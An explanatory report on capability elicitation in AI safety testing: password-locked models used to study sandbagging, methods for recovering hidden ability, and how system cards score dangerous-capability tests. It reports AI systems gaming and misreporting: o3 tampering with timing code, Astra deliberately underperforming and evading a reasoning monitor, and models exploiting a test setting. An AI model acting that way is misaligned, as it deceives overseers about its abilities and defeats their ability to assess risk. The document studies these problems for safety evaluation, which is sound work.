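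The newest models may also need fewer tokens than the general pattern suggests. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, and it did so in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The cap therefore barely lowered either model's measured performance on these tasks. AISI is now looking for what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would find by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing as the token limit rises.

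## Checking elicitation on models whose hidden ability is known

When a model does better with more tokens, evaluators learn that the first test underestimated it, but not how much ability the better score still misses. To find out, researchers need a model whose full ability they know. They make one by training a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular phrase. The score with the phrase shows what the model can do, and researchers then see how much of it they can recover without the phrase:

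recovery = (S_elicited − S_locked) / (S_unlocked − S_locked)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the phrase and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden ability.

### Locking a model with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs in code. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate a version of itself specialised for the task when the prompt contained the password, and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when it did not. The password was an ordinary sentence describing the problem as special. Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one rather than react to just any extra sentence.

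The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

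Poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 Anthropic evaluation, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The same problem would arise with any ability that exceeds what people can demonstrate.

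If evaluators can't write a correct answer but can recognise one, they can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. In one version, the researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems once each, trained it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves very few of the problems.

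Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If a locked model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a round of 640 attempts contains about six correct answers. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about 6% of rounds contain a correct answer, and at one in a million, there is a 3% chance of finding one in all 50 rounds. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested a lock that made the model produce random tokens, and reinforcement learning generally failed to remove it. Training on demonstrations removed this lock almost as easily as the others, because demonstrations supply the successes that the model can't find by itself. In 2026, researchers showed that training can also make a model resist elicitation by reinforcement learning.

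### What repeated sampling could recover

Greenblatt and colleagues scored one greedy answer per problem, so their results don't directly show what repeated sampling would have recovered. The failures of reinforcement learning suggest that repeated sampling would have recovered little from the strongest locks, since both methods depend on the model producing a correct answer by chance.

A simple model of a lock shows why. Suppose that on a small share ε of attempts the lock fails and the model answers with its full ability. If the weak model's success rate is w and the full success rate is s, the locked model succeeds with probability

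p = (1 − ε)w + εs

Suppose the weak model never solves a problem (w = 0) and the unlocked model solves it 60% of the time (s = 0.6). If the lock fails on 1% of attempts, each sample has a 0.6% chance of being correct (p = 0.6%), and about 500 samples have a 95% chance of including a correct answer. If the lock fails once in a million attempts, the evaluator needs about 5 million samples for the same chance.

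If the lock never fails, the locked model's pass@k equals the weak model's for every k. The evaluator's samples would look exactly like the weaker model's, so a forecast fitted to them would predict the weaker model's results at any number of attempts. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that locked models were harder to detect from their outputs when their training imitated a real weaker model than when it relied only on instructions to do badly. Imitating the weaker model's token probabilities as well as its chosen tokens also helped hide the lock.

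### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Hofstätter and colleagues compared three elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025): prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They tested the methods on password-locked models and on a harder kind, circuit-broken models, whose further training disrupts their activations when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked on programming, and steering failed.

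Le and colleagues dispute the verdict on steering. Their method sets one component of the activations to the value it has when the model answers honestly, whereas earlier methods added a fixed amount to the activations. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. Changing a random component recovered almost nothing. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the method recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for a Gemma model.

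This comparison favours steering, because Le and colleagues measured the honest values by running the models with the password. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding something would not have it. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28% in a test on hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning doesn't require the password, though it does require correct answers. Steering also failed when the researchers took the component from a model prompted to underperform and applied it to one with a trained-in lock.

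Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on four Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* without using the password. Their own method adjusts a small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. It selects the heads whose links with related heads weaken most when the model underperforms. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

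| Method | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
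| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

No method did best on all four models. On the two password-locked models, both kinds of fine-tuning did much worse than five examples in the prompt, which seems to contradict the earlier results. Fine-tuning may have done worse because its demonstrations came from MMLU, while Le and colleagues report that these models' locks involve WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. But the examples in the prompts also came from MMLU, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

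Prompting is unreliable too. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform on MMLU and gave them five correct examples. The examples raised the score of Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73% but lowered that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who tried only one method could therefore miss most of a model's ability, even if that method had worked well on another model.

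Measured recovery also depends on how evaluators score the answers. Le and colleagues tested steering on a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. Steering appeared to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent. Recovery was only 35% when they counted only coherent answers, which are what someone seeking usable instructions would need.

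### When training raises the score too far

Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely from training that extends the range of behaviour a model can reach. Training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each do both. Good demonstrations can teach behaviour that the model would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what was already there. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the same distinction.

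Taylor and colleagues encountered this problem in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose and three of which were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to identify the underperforming models. After 160 hours without training the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly. It then had another 80 hours with training allowed.

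The second team fine-tuned models on a single correct transcript from a stronger model. This removed the underperformance every time the researchers tried it on a task where a model was hiding its ability, including in tests after the contest, but it often raised the score too far. One model, Oak, hid its ability only on capture-the-flag tasks, where the password raised its score by 13 percentage points and training on one transcript raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270%. A decoy also gained 10 points on a science test, and the team wrongly concluded that it was underperforming. The team classified two of the five models correctly.

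A recovery above 100% doesn't prove that the training taught the task. The password removes only the planted lock, so the model may still have used its tools badly or misunderstood the answer format, and the demonstration may have fixed that. One transcript also can't contain the knowledge needed for hundreds of unrelated questions, but it can be enough when one solution works every time. In the contest's tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the transcript.

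The most useful control is to give the same training to a copy of the model that has no lock. If that copy had gained 22 points on Oak's task, the lock would account for only the other 13 points of the locked model's gain. This control doesn't show whether training taught the copy something new or helped it use ability it already had, since either could raise its score. Testing on new problems that need different solutions helps rule out copying from the demonstrations, although a model might still learn a general method from them.

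Another control is to train on bad answers. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, and scores rose slightly on two of four tasks. Those answers contained none of the hidden ability, so the training itself must have partly unlocked the models. The gain was small compared with that from good demonstrations.

Evaluators should also use one set of questions to decide when to stop training and a different set to measure the result. The team in the contest chose the stage of training with the largest gain on the evaluation itself, which tends to exaggerate the gain. This problem matters more when the test is small and the scores are noisy.

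In a real evaluation, evaluators may not have an unlocked copy to compare with. The team in the contest had a harmless reference model, but it was weaker than the two underperforming ones, and its score on one reasoning test also rose by 10 points after training. Whether evaluators need to separate teaching from elicitation depends on the threat. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can reach the higher score whether training taught the ability or elicited it, but if users can only send prompts, a score after training may overstate the danger.

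The task the demonstration comes from also matters. Cedar, the other underperforming model, scored below its ability on many tasks, and training it on a science question raised its score on capture-the-flag tasks by 17 points. Training Oak on other tasks barely raised its capture-the-flag score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task that the evaluation tests, which in practice requires at least one correct solution to it.

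### Refusals as a separate cause of low scores

Testing a helpful-only model keeps refusals from lowering the score, but the model may still underperform in other ways. When Taylor and colleagues trained the contest models not to refuse, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks also fell. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden ability this way, but their training questions were often much more similar to those in the evaluation.

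*The Safety Gap Toolkit* multiplies a model's willingness to answer by a proxy for its dangerous knowledge. To measure knowledge separately from willingness, it takes the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability on each knowledge question, even when the model's most likely response is a refusal.

The researchers applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. On biology, the knowledge score rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the safeguarded models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, which kept the product below 0.05 at nearly every size. Without safeguards, models answered up to 95%, a rate at which the product would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. The gap between safeguarded and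 unsafeguarded models therefore grows with model size, and testing only the safeguarded ones would not reveal the increase. The researchers found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

According to the paper, two model families are too few to establish a general pattern, and the models tested had limited safeguards, so results might differ for models built to resist tampering. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One of the paper's two approaches lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although multiple-choice scores hardly changed. Testing a helpful-only model damaged in this way could underestimate the original model's knowledge.

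Multiplying two averages also assumes that willingness and knowledge are unrelated. If a model answers half of the dangerous questions and knows the answers to half, the product is 0.25. But the true figure is 0.5 if it answers exactly the questions it knows, and zero if it answers only those it doesn't know.

### How natural underperformance may differ

A planted lock may be easier to remove than natural underperformance, because it can be a simple rule that depends on one phrase, and the researchers have usually trained the model to do the task well just before hiding the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models that had the lock from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that learned the task first and were locked later, although the total was still small.

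Planted locks can also give reinforcement learning an unrealistic advantage. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, so even the weak models' poor answers were real attempts at the task and occasionally succeeded. A model that hides an ability for other reasons might never seriously attempt the task.

In other ways, planted cases may be harder than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the evaluators' methods.

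Le and colleagues tested a somewhat more natural case. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers whenever the prompt hinted at an evaluation. The model scored 85% without a hint and 4% with one, and steering recovered 99% of the difference. But when they trained models in a similar way to underperform in free text, in three of the four usable runs steering could not recover the ability without damaging the writing.

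Greenblatt and colleagues think their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance. If nobody has specially trained a model to do a task well, eliciting its ability may take far more demonstrations than the handful that unlocked most of their password-locked models.

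## What developers and safety frameworks report

Unlike researchers who plant a hidden ability in a model, the developer of a new model can't work out how much of an ability its methods missed. Outsiders mostly have to judge the developer's tests from the system card, a document published with the model that describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. A low score in a system card is hard to interpret unless the developer states how many attempts the model made, how those attempts were combined into one score and how much help the model had.

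### Several scoring rules in one card

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for its models o3 and o4-mini. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the card is a useful example because it gives the number of attempts for many of its tests.

| Test | Attempts per task | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 16 | pass@12 |
| Simulated online shop, unaided or with hints | 30 | pass@12 |
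| Simulated online shop, with part of the solution | 30 | pass@1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 4 | pass@1 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 1 | pass@1 |
| Sabotage tests by Apollo Research | up to 5 | best attempt |

OpenAI justifies pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified on the grounds that the model, like a real software engineer, has to make its change without knowing the tests that will grade it. Someone attacking a computer can see whether an exploit worked, so pass@12 is a reasonable choice for the hacking tests. The argument for pass@1 is weaker when the risk being measured is that models might speed up AI research, as it is with SWE-bench Verified. Pass@1 understates what a model could do for an AI developer, the user who matters most for that risk, because a developer can write tests, pay for ten attempts and ask an engineer to choose among them.

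Given 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag task, o3 solved 89% of the high-school-level tasks, 68% of the college-level tasks and 59% of the professional-level tasks. OpenAI judged that neither model succeeded often enough at the professional level to count as High, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's description of the test gives no pass mark, so readers can't tell how far short 59% fell.

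The calculation of pass@12 is also unclear. OpenAI ran 16 attempts and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If a model succeeds once in 16 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@12 is 75%, because a randomly chosen set of 12 includes the success three times out of four. If "the best set" means the most favourable 12, the task counts as solved and the score is equivalent to pass@16. That would slightly overstate the models' ability, which is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a capability.

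The simulated networks matter more, because OpenAI relied on them to conclude that the two models did not pose a high risk of carrying out cyber operations on their own. No model completed the online shop unaided or with hints. After 30 failures, a model's success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, which would give it about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. On a second, easier network, OpenAI ran only 16 attempts per configuration, and again no model succeeded without the partial solution. The success rate there could be as high as 17%, which would give an 89% chance of success in 12 attempts. A reported pass@12 of zero is therefore weak evidence that the true pass@12 is low. On the easier network, o4-mini had also reached every intermediate milestone unaided and failed only at the last exploit, so a rare success would not have been surprising.

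OpenAI computes its confidence intervals for pass@1 by resampling the recorded attempts at each problem. It warns that these intervals can be too narrow when a success rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. For example, if a model fails all four attempts at a problem, resampling can only produce failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the exact 95% upper limit is 53%.

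Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported the best score from up to five attempts, but some models had only one attempt at some tests. If two equally able models each scored 1 in a fifth of their attempts and 0 in the rest, the one given five attempts would have an average best score of 0.67, while the one given a single attempt would average 0.2. Apollo calls its results a conservative lower bound, which is fair for each model separately but doesn't make the models' scores comparable.

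### One expert, a panel of experts and a model

Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts, and voting affects both scores. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote a test of 60 four-option questions on practical laboratory knowledge that people seldom write down. OpenAI compares models with two human scores on this test. An expert with a PhD at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus, which takes the most common expert response to each question, scored 80%. In the 2025 card, every model on the chart except o3-mini scored above 63%, and none of the o3 and o4-mini models scored above 80%.

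A reader could conclude that the models outperformed most experts or that they fell short of expert level. Much of the gap between the two human scores probably comes from voting, which removes mistakes that the experts don't share. Voting could do the same for a model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 42 of the 60 questions and 40% of the time on the other 18. Its average accuracy is 75%, below the experts' consensus score of 80%. If its wrong answers on the 18 harder questions are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the right answer is the most common on every question, and a vote over many samples scores close to 100%. If it instead chooses the same wrong option 50% of the time on each harder question, the vote scores close to 70%. A model with the same average accuracy can therefore score above or below the experts' consensus, depending on the scoring rule and how its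 errors cluster.

Comparing a model's vote with the experts' vote treats both sides alike, as does comparing one model answer with one expert answer. Mixed comparisons can still be useful. A novice who can't check answers can cheaply ask a model 32 times but can't easily assemble a panel of virologists, so comparing the model's vote with a single expert's answer realistically shows what the model adds. Comparing a single model answer with a panel's vote is least favorable to the model. A developer who used that comparison to show that a model is below a threshold would need to explain why no user would ask the model more than once.

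The human standard is also imprecise because it is based on only 60 questions. If the questions were a random sample of possible questions, 48 right answers out of 60 would be compatible with a true score between about 68% and 88%.

The labels on these standards can also change. On ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must explain why a laboratory procedure failed, a 2025 OpenAI system card called 54% the experts' consensus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), for its most capable model at the time, lists 54% as the 80th percentile of individual experts. Both cards refer to 108 questions and 19 scientists. The consensus score and the 80th percentile are different standards that may happen to have the same value, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change.

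The 2026 card's written descriptions of its biology tests don't state how many answers OpenAI drew per question or how it combined them, but the scores on two of the tests are probably average accuracy rather than the result of a majority vote. Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, which is 44.67 questions out of 108. A single answer or a majority vote on each question would normally give a whole number. The score does match 134 correct answers out of 324, which is what averaging three answers per question would give. The virology score, 55.78% of 322 questions, isn't a whole number of questions either, even though that test gives no partial credit.

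### Refusals and safeguards

A model that refuses a dangerous question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for the tests related to its High threshold in biology, one that counts refusals as wrong and one that counts them as right. The difference between them is the share of refusals, so readers can calculate a third score that excludes refusals. The table shows all three for Astra, in per cent.

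| Test | Threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Practical knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 |

How refusals are scored changes the outcome only on the 60-question practical knowledge test. Astra's scores there correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. It would reach the 80% threshold if it answered 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. Random guessing would get about four of them right and bring the score to 70%. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others, but its accuracy on them could be higher or lower.

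Counting every refusal as correct gives what OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound on performance. This bound accounts only for refusals, not for the gains that might come from a better prompt or more samples, or for a model that answers wrongly on purpose.

For tests related to the higher Critical threshold, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version. This version scored lower than the released model, 0.35 versus 0.40, on a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein. OpenAI reports the higher result in its table, which is sensible because training a model not to refuse can damage other abilities, as Taylor and colleagues found in their contest over deliberate underperformance.

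A model's scores without safeguards indicate what it could do for someone who removed or evaded them, while its scores with safeguards indicate what an ordinary user can obtain. In the 2025 card, o3's helpful-only version scored above 20% in every category of a set of long questions about biological threats, while the launch version refused all the questions about operational planning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two versions. The Fable version has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available for general use. A score on a dangerous task is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which version it tested.

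Developers also have to choose an aggregation rule when they test safeguards. OpenAI has used two worst-case rules, both stricter than an average over all attacks. To measure how well Astra resists attackers who adapt over several turns, it counts a defence as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks, which is pass^k applied to safety. In its card for the older model o1, OpenAI (2024) scored the model's safety on each request against only the most effective 10% of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

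### What recent cards state and leave out

OpenAI's card for Astra is more informative on cybersecurity. It reports both pass@1 and pass@4 on SRE-Bench, where the model must work out how compiled programs function without seeing their source code. With four attempts, Astra scored 99.2% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.7%. With one attempt, the scores were 88.0% and 55.9%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of the launch figures.

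Together, the two figures show how a model's failures are distributed across tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@4 would have been 96%. Its actual pass@4 of 68.7% means it nearly always failed on some tasks and usually succeeded on others, so a few more attempts would have added little. The benchmark's 262 tasks come from only 19 programs, and a model that understands one program may solve many of its tasks, so the scores are less precise than they would be with 262 independent tasks.

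ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, has a more generous scoring rule. OpenAI ran five attempts at each flaw and checked for 16 signs of progress, from triggering the faulty code to taking full control of the program. A sign counts if it appears in any of the five attempts, and full control in one attempt counts as all 16. If one attempt shows signs 1 to 6, another shows 1 to 4 plus 7 and 8, and the rest show none, the score is eight out of 16, even though no single attempt showed more than six. The rule suits a search for any trace of ability, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model can combine the steps in one attempt. Astra scored 100%, and OpenAI suspects that knowledge of old flaws inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

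OpenAI's written account also omits other details. OpenAI capped the tokens on ExploitGym, a larger set of exploitation tasks, but doesn't give the cap. It also ran "several" long tests in which Astra attacked a real browser and a real operating system. For these it states the scaffold, the reasoning setting and the limit of 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task), but not the number of runs or the tokens used. For the risk of AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports that Astra fixed 78.05% of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research (32 bugs) and that this was below its threshold for High, but it doesn't state the threshold. If the 41 bugs are treated as a random sample of such bugs, the result is compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 88%, so it would be much stronger evidence that Astra is below a threshold of 95% than below one of 80%.

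Anthropic released Mythos Preview, an earlier model, only to trusted cyber defenders. According to *Section 3* of an online summary of its system card, the cyber tests used the default temperature and top-p setting, with extended reasoning switched off and a separate tool that let the model think between steps. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench hacking tasks that Anthropic ran, with a pass@1 of 100%, so better settings could not have raised that score, though they might have raised the score on a harder test. "Default" is also an incomplete description, because readers need the top-p value to know whether the threshold removed any tokens.

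Comparisons between companies can miss details of how a model was tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which test details each company discloses. One entry credits a company with disclosing its environment and elicitation set-up, and gives the ability to run Bash commands and Python code as an example. This information is useful, but readers can't tell from it how many attempts the model had or how many tokens it could use. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compares system cards and concludes that the public can only partly trace how developers reach release decisions.

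### What outside testers found

Outside testers can sometimes reveal poor elicitation by getting a better result from the same model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, supplied the virology questions in OpenAI's tests and also tested a pre-release version of Astra. It measured 57.8%, excluding refusals, on what appears to be the same question set. The equivalent figure from OpenAI's scores is 60.2%. The 2.4-point difference could easily come from chance or from changes between the two versions of the model. The agreement suggests that neither tester made a major mistake, but if both used similar prompts and budgets, both could have missed the same ability.

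The results differed more on cybersecurity. Irregular, the security company that also worked with AISI on token budgets, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra only a goal, source code and standard tools. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These results show how misleading a negative result from one tester can be. Irregular's result alone could have suggested that Astra was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI concluded it had reached. The two groups tested different targets, so comparing their results doesn't cleanly measure an elicitation gap.

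Irregular also reported how many of ten long attack scenarios each model solved at least once, along with its average success rate across attempts. Astra solved nine scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, solved six at least once and averaged 27%. Astra's score was 1.5 times the older model's on the first measure and more than twice as high on the second.

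Access limits what outside testers can find. METR had 15 days to test earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, METR thinks outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model, and that stronger assurances may require testing during development, testing for sandbagging and accounting for known elicitation gaps. AISI had too little time to finish its long-task tests of how easily people could monitor Astra.

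METR's work on o3 also shows why someone has to read the successful attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but in five of 24 attempts it tampered with the code that measured the time. METR scored these attempts as zero. If METR had trusted the recorded times and kept the best of 12 attempts, there would have been about a 94% chance that at least one of the 12 had a false time.

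### From a lower bound to a threshold decision

In its 2025 and 2026 cards, OpenAI describes its capability results as lower bounds and says that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer attempts and other scaffolds might get more from the models. A lower bound is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Astra's attacks on the browser and the operating system are evidence of that kind, and better elicitation could only strengthen that evidence.

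In biology, by contrast, OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical, because the model didn't reach the threshold on any of four tests, three of them new. A model is Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound on what the model can do. The table gives the scores reported in the card's text.

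| Test | Threshold | Released model | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of altered virus shells | 0.600 | 0.528 | — |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus of bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The scores are well below the thresholds on the second and third tests, but on the first, a gain of 0.072 from better elicitation would have been enough to reach the threshold. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so the thresholds are uncertain as well as the scores.

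A safety margin is a way to allow for missing ability. If S is the measured score, T the threshold and m the largest gain that the developer thinks better elicitation could bring, the developer treats the model as over the threshold when

S + m ≥ T

With a margin of 0.08, Astra would have crossed the threshold on the first test. OpenAI does not mention such a margin in its account of these tests. A margin is only as reliable as the evidence for m, and McFadyen and colleagues found that gains from larger token budgets varied widely between models and benchmarks.

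A very low score can also be a sign that the test doesn't work. One OpenAI test gave models groups of five candidate proteins and asked which ones bind to a target, without telling them that each group contained exactly one binder. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If credit depends on naming the right candidate, picking one at random would score about 20%. Scores so far below chance suggest that something other than a lack of biological knowledge held the models back. They may have named several candidates. OpenAI has retired the test, mainly because some versions of the model worked out the number of true binders from the name of a setting on the test computer.

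A margin would also fail if a model deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide this, a monitor reading its written reasoning missed about nine in ten of the questions it got wrong on purpose. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. These experiments measure what the model can do when told to, and aren't evidence that it underperformed in the biology tests. But a developer who wants to rule out an ability now has to argue that the model was not inclined to hide it, since monitoring can't establish that it didn't.

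### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

A developer that can't rule out an ability can apply the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone seeking biological weapons, and released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies with people might eventually change the conclusion.

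If a policy requires safeguards only once a model is proven dangerous, weak elicitation leads to weaker safeguards, so a developer gains from testing badly. A precautionary policy instead requires safeguards until the developer can show that they are unnecessary, so weak tests leave them in place. Those safeguards also hinder legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses.

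Precaution works for one threshold at a time. Once a developer treats every new model as High, the High tests no longer affect its decisions, and the same difficulty arises at the next threshold. OpenAI applied precaution to the High threshold in biology but used low scores to conclude that Astra was below Critical.

A developer can also compare a new model with an older one that it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying traits. This approach saves work and avoids setting an exact threshold, but it is sound only if the tests elicited both models' abilities equally well. If a fixed token budget hides more of the newer model's ability, the two models can score the same even though the newer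 one is stronger. Any mistake in the assessment of the older model also carries over to the new one.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts most of this reasoning but objects that the tests of autonomy are fully saturated, which leaves Anthropic relying on impressions. When every recent model scores near the top of a test, the scores can't show which model is more dangerous. According to *Section 2* of the summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 to put less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single pass mark would ignore, such as a network attack that a model nearly completed. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because no stated score would have changed the decision.

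### How a gap delays detection

When developers test a series of improving models, an elicitation gap delays their recognition that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Suppose a well-equipped attacker could score 40 now, that this score rises by 20 points a year, and that stronger safeguards are due at 60. The attacker reaches 60 after one year. If the developer's tests always fall 10 points short, the measured score reaches 60 six months later. In general, the delay in years is the gap divided by the yearly rise in the score. Testing only once every four months can extend the delay in this example to ten months.

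The delay is longer if the gap grows. Suppose the measured score also starts at 40 but rises by only 12 points a year, because newer models need larger budgets than the test allows. It reaches 60 after 20 months, eight months after the attacker does. A margin of 8 points would correct this, since the measured score after one year is 52. At a second threshold of 80, which the attacker reaches after two years, the measured score is 64 and the developer needs a margin of 16. A margin estimated on one generation of models can therefore be too small for the next. Faster progress increases the required margin and gives the developer less time to notice that the old one is too small.

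AISI suggests also using elicitation experiments to forecast, since what a model can do today with expensive help may resemble what a later model can do without it. A developer could test each model with its usual set-up and again with a much larger budget, and start preparing safeguards when the larger-budget score crosses the threshold.

### What frameworks and protocols ask for

Company safety frameworks mostly define which abilities call for stronger safeguards. For example, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The definition does not specify a success rate, number of attempts or budget. A model "can" do this whether its attacks work once in 1,000 tries or once in two, although the lower rate would cost an attacker much more.

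Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a separate tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that a model would need to recognise a test and underperform without being caught. The framework thus at least links how far the tests can be trusted to the abilities of the model being tested.

AISI approaches the problem from the testers' side. Its protocol is a checklist for running elicitation experiments, and includes these steps:

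- Choose a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study.
- Keep the examples used to develop prompts separate from the test, and allow for differences between the two.
- Look for gross failures, such as a tool that the model can't use properly, and fix them.
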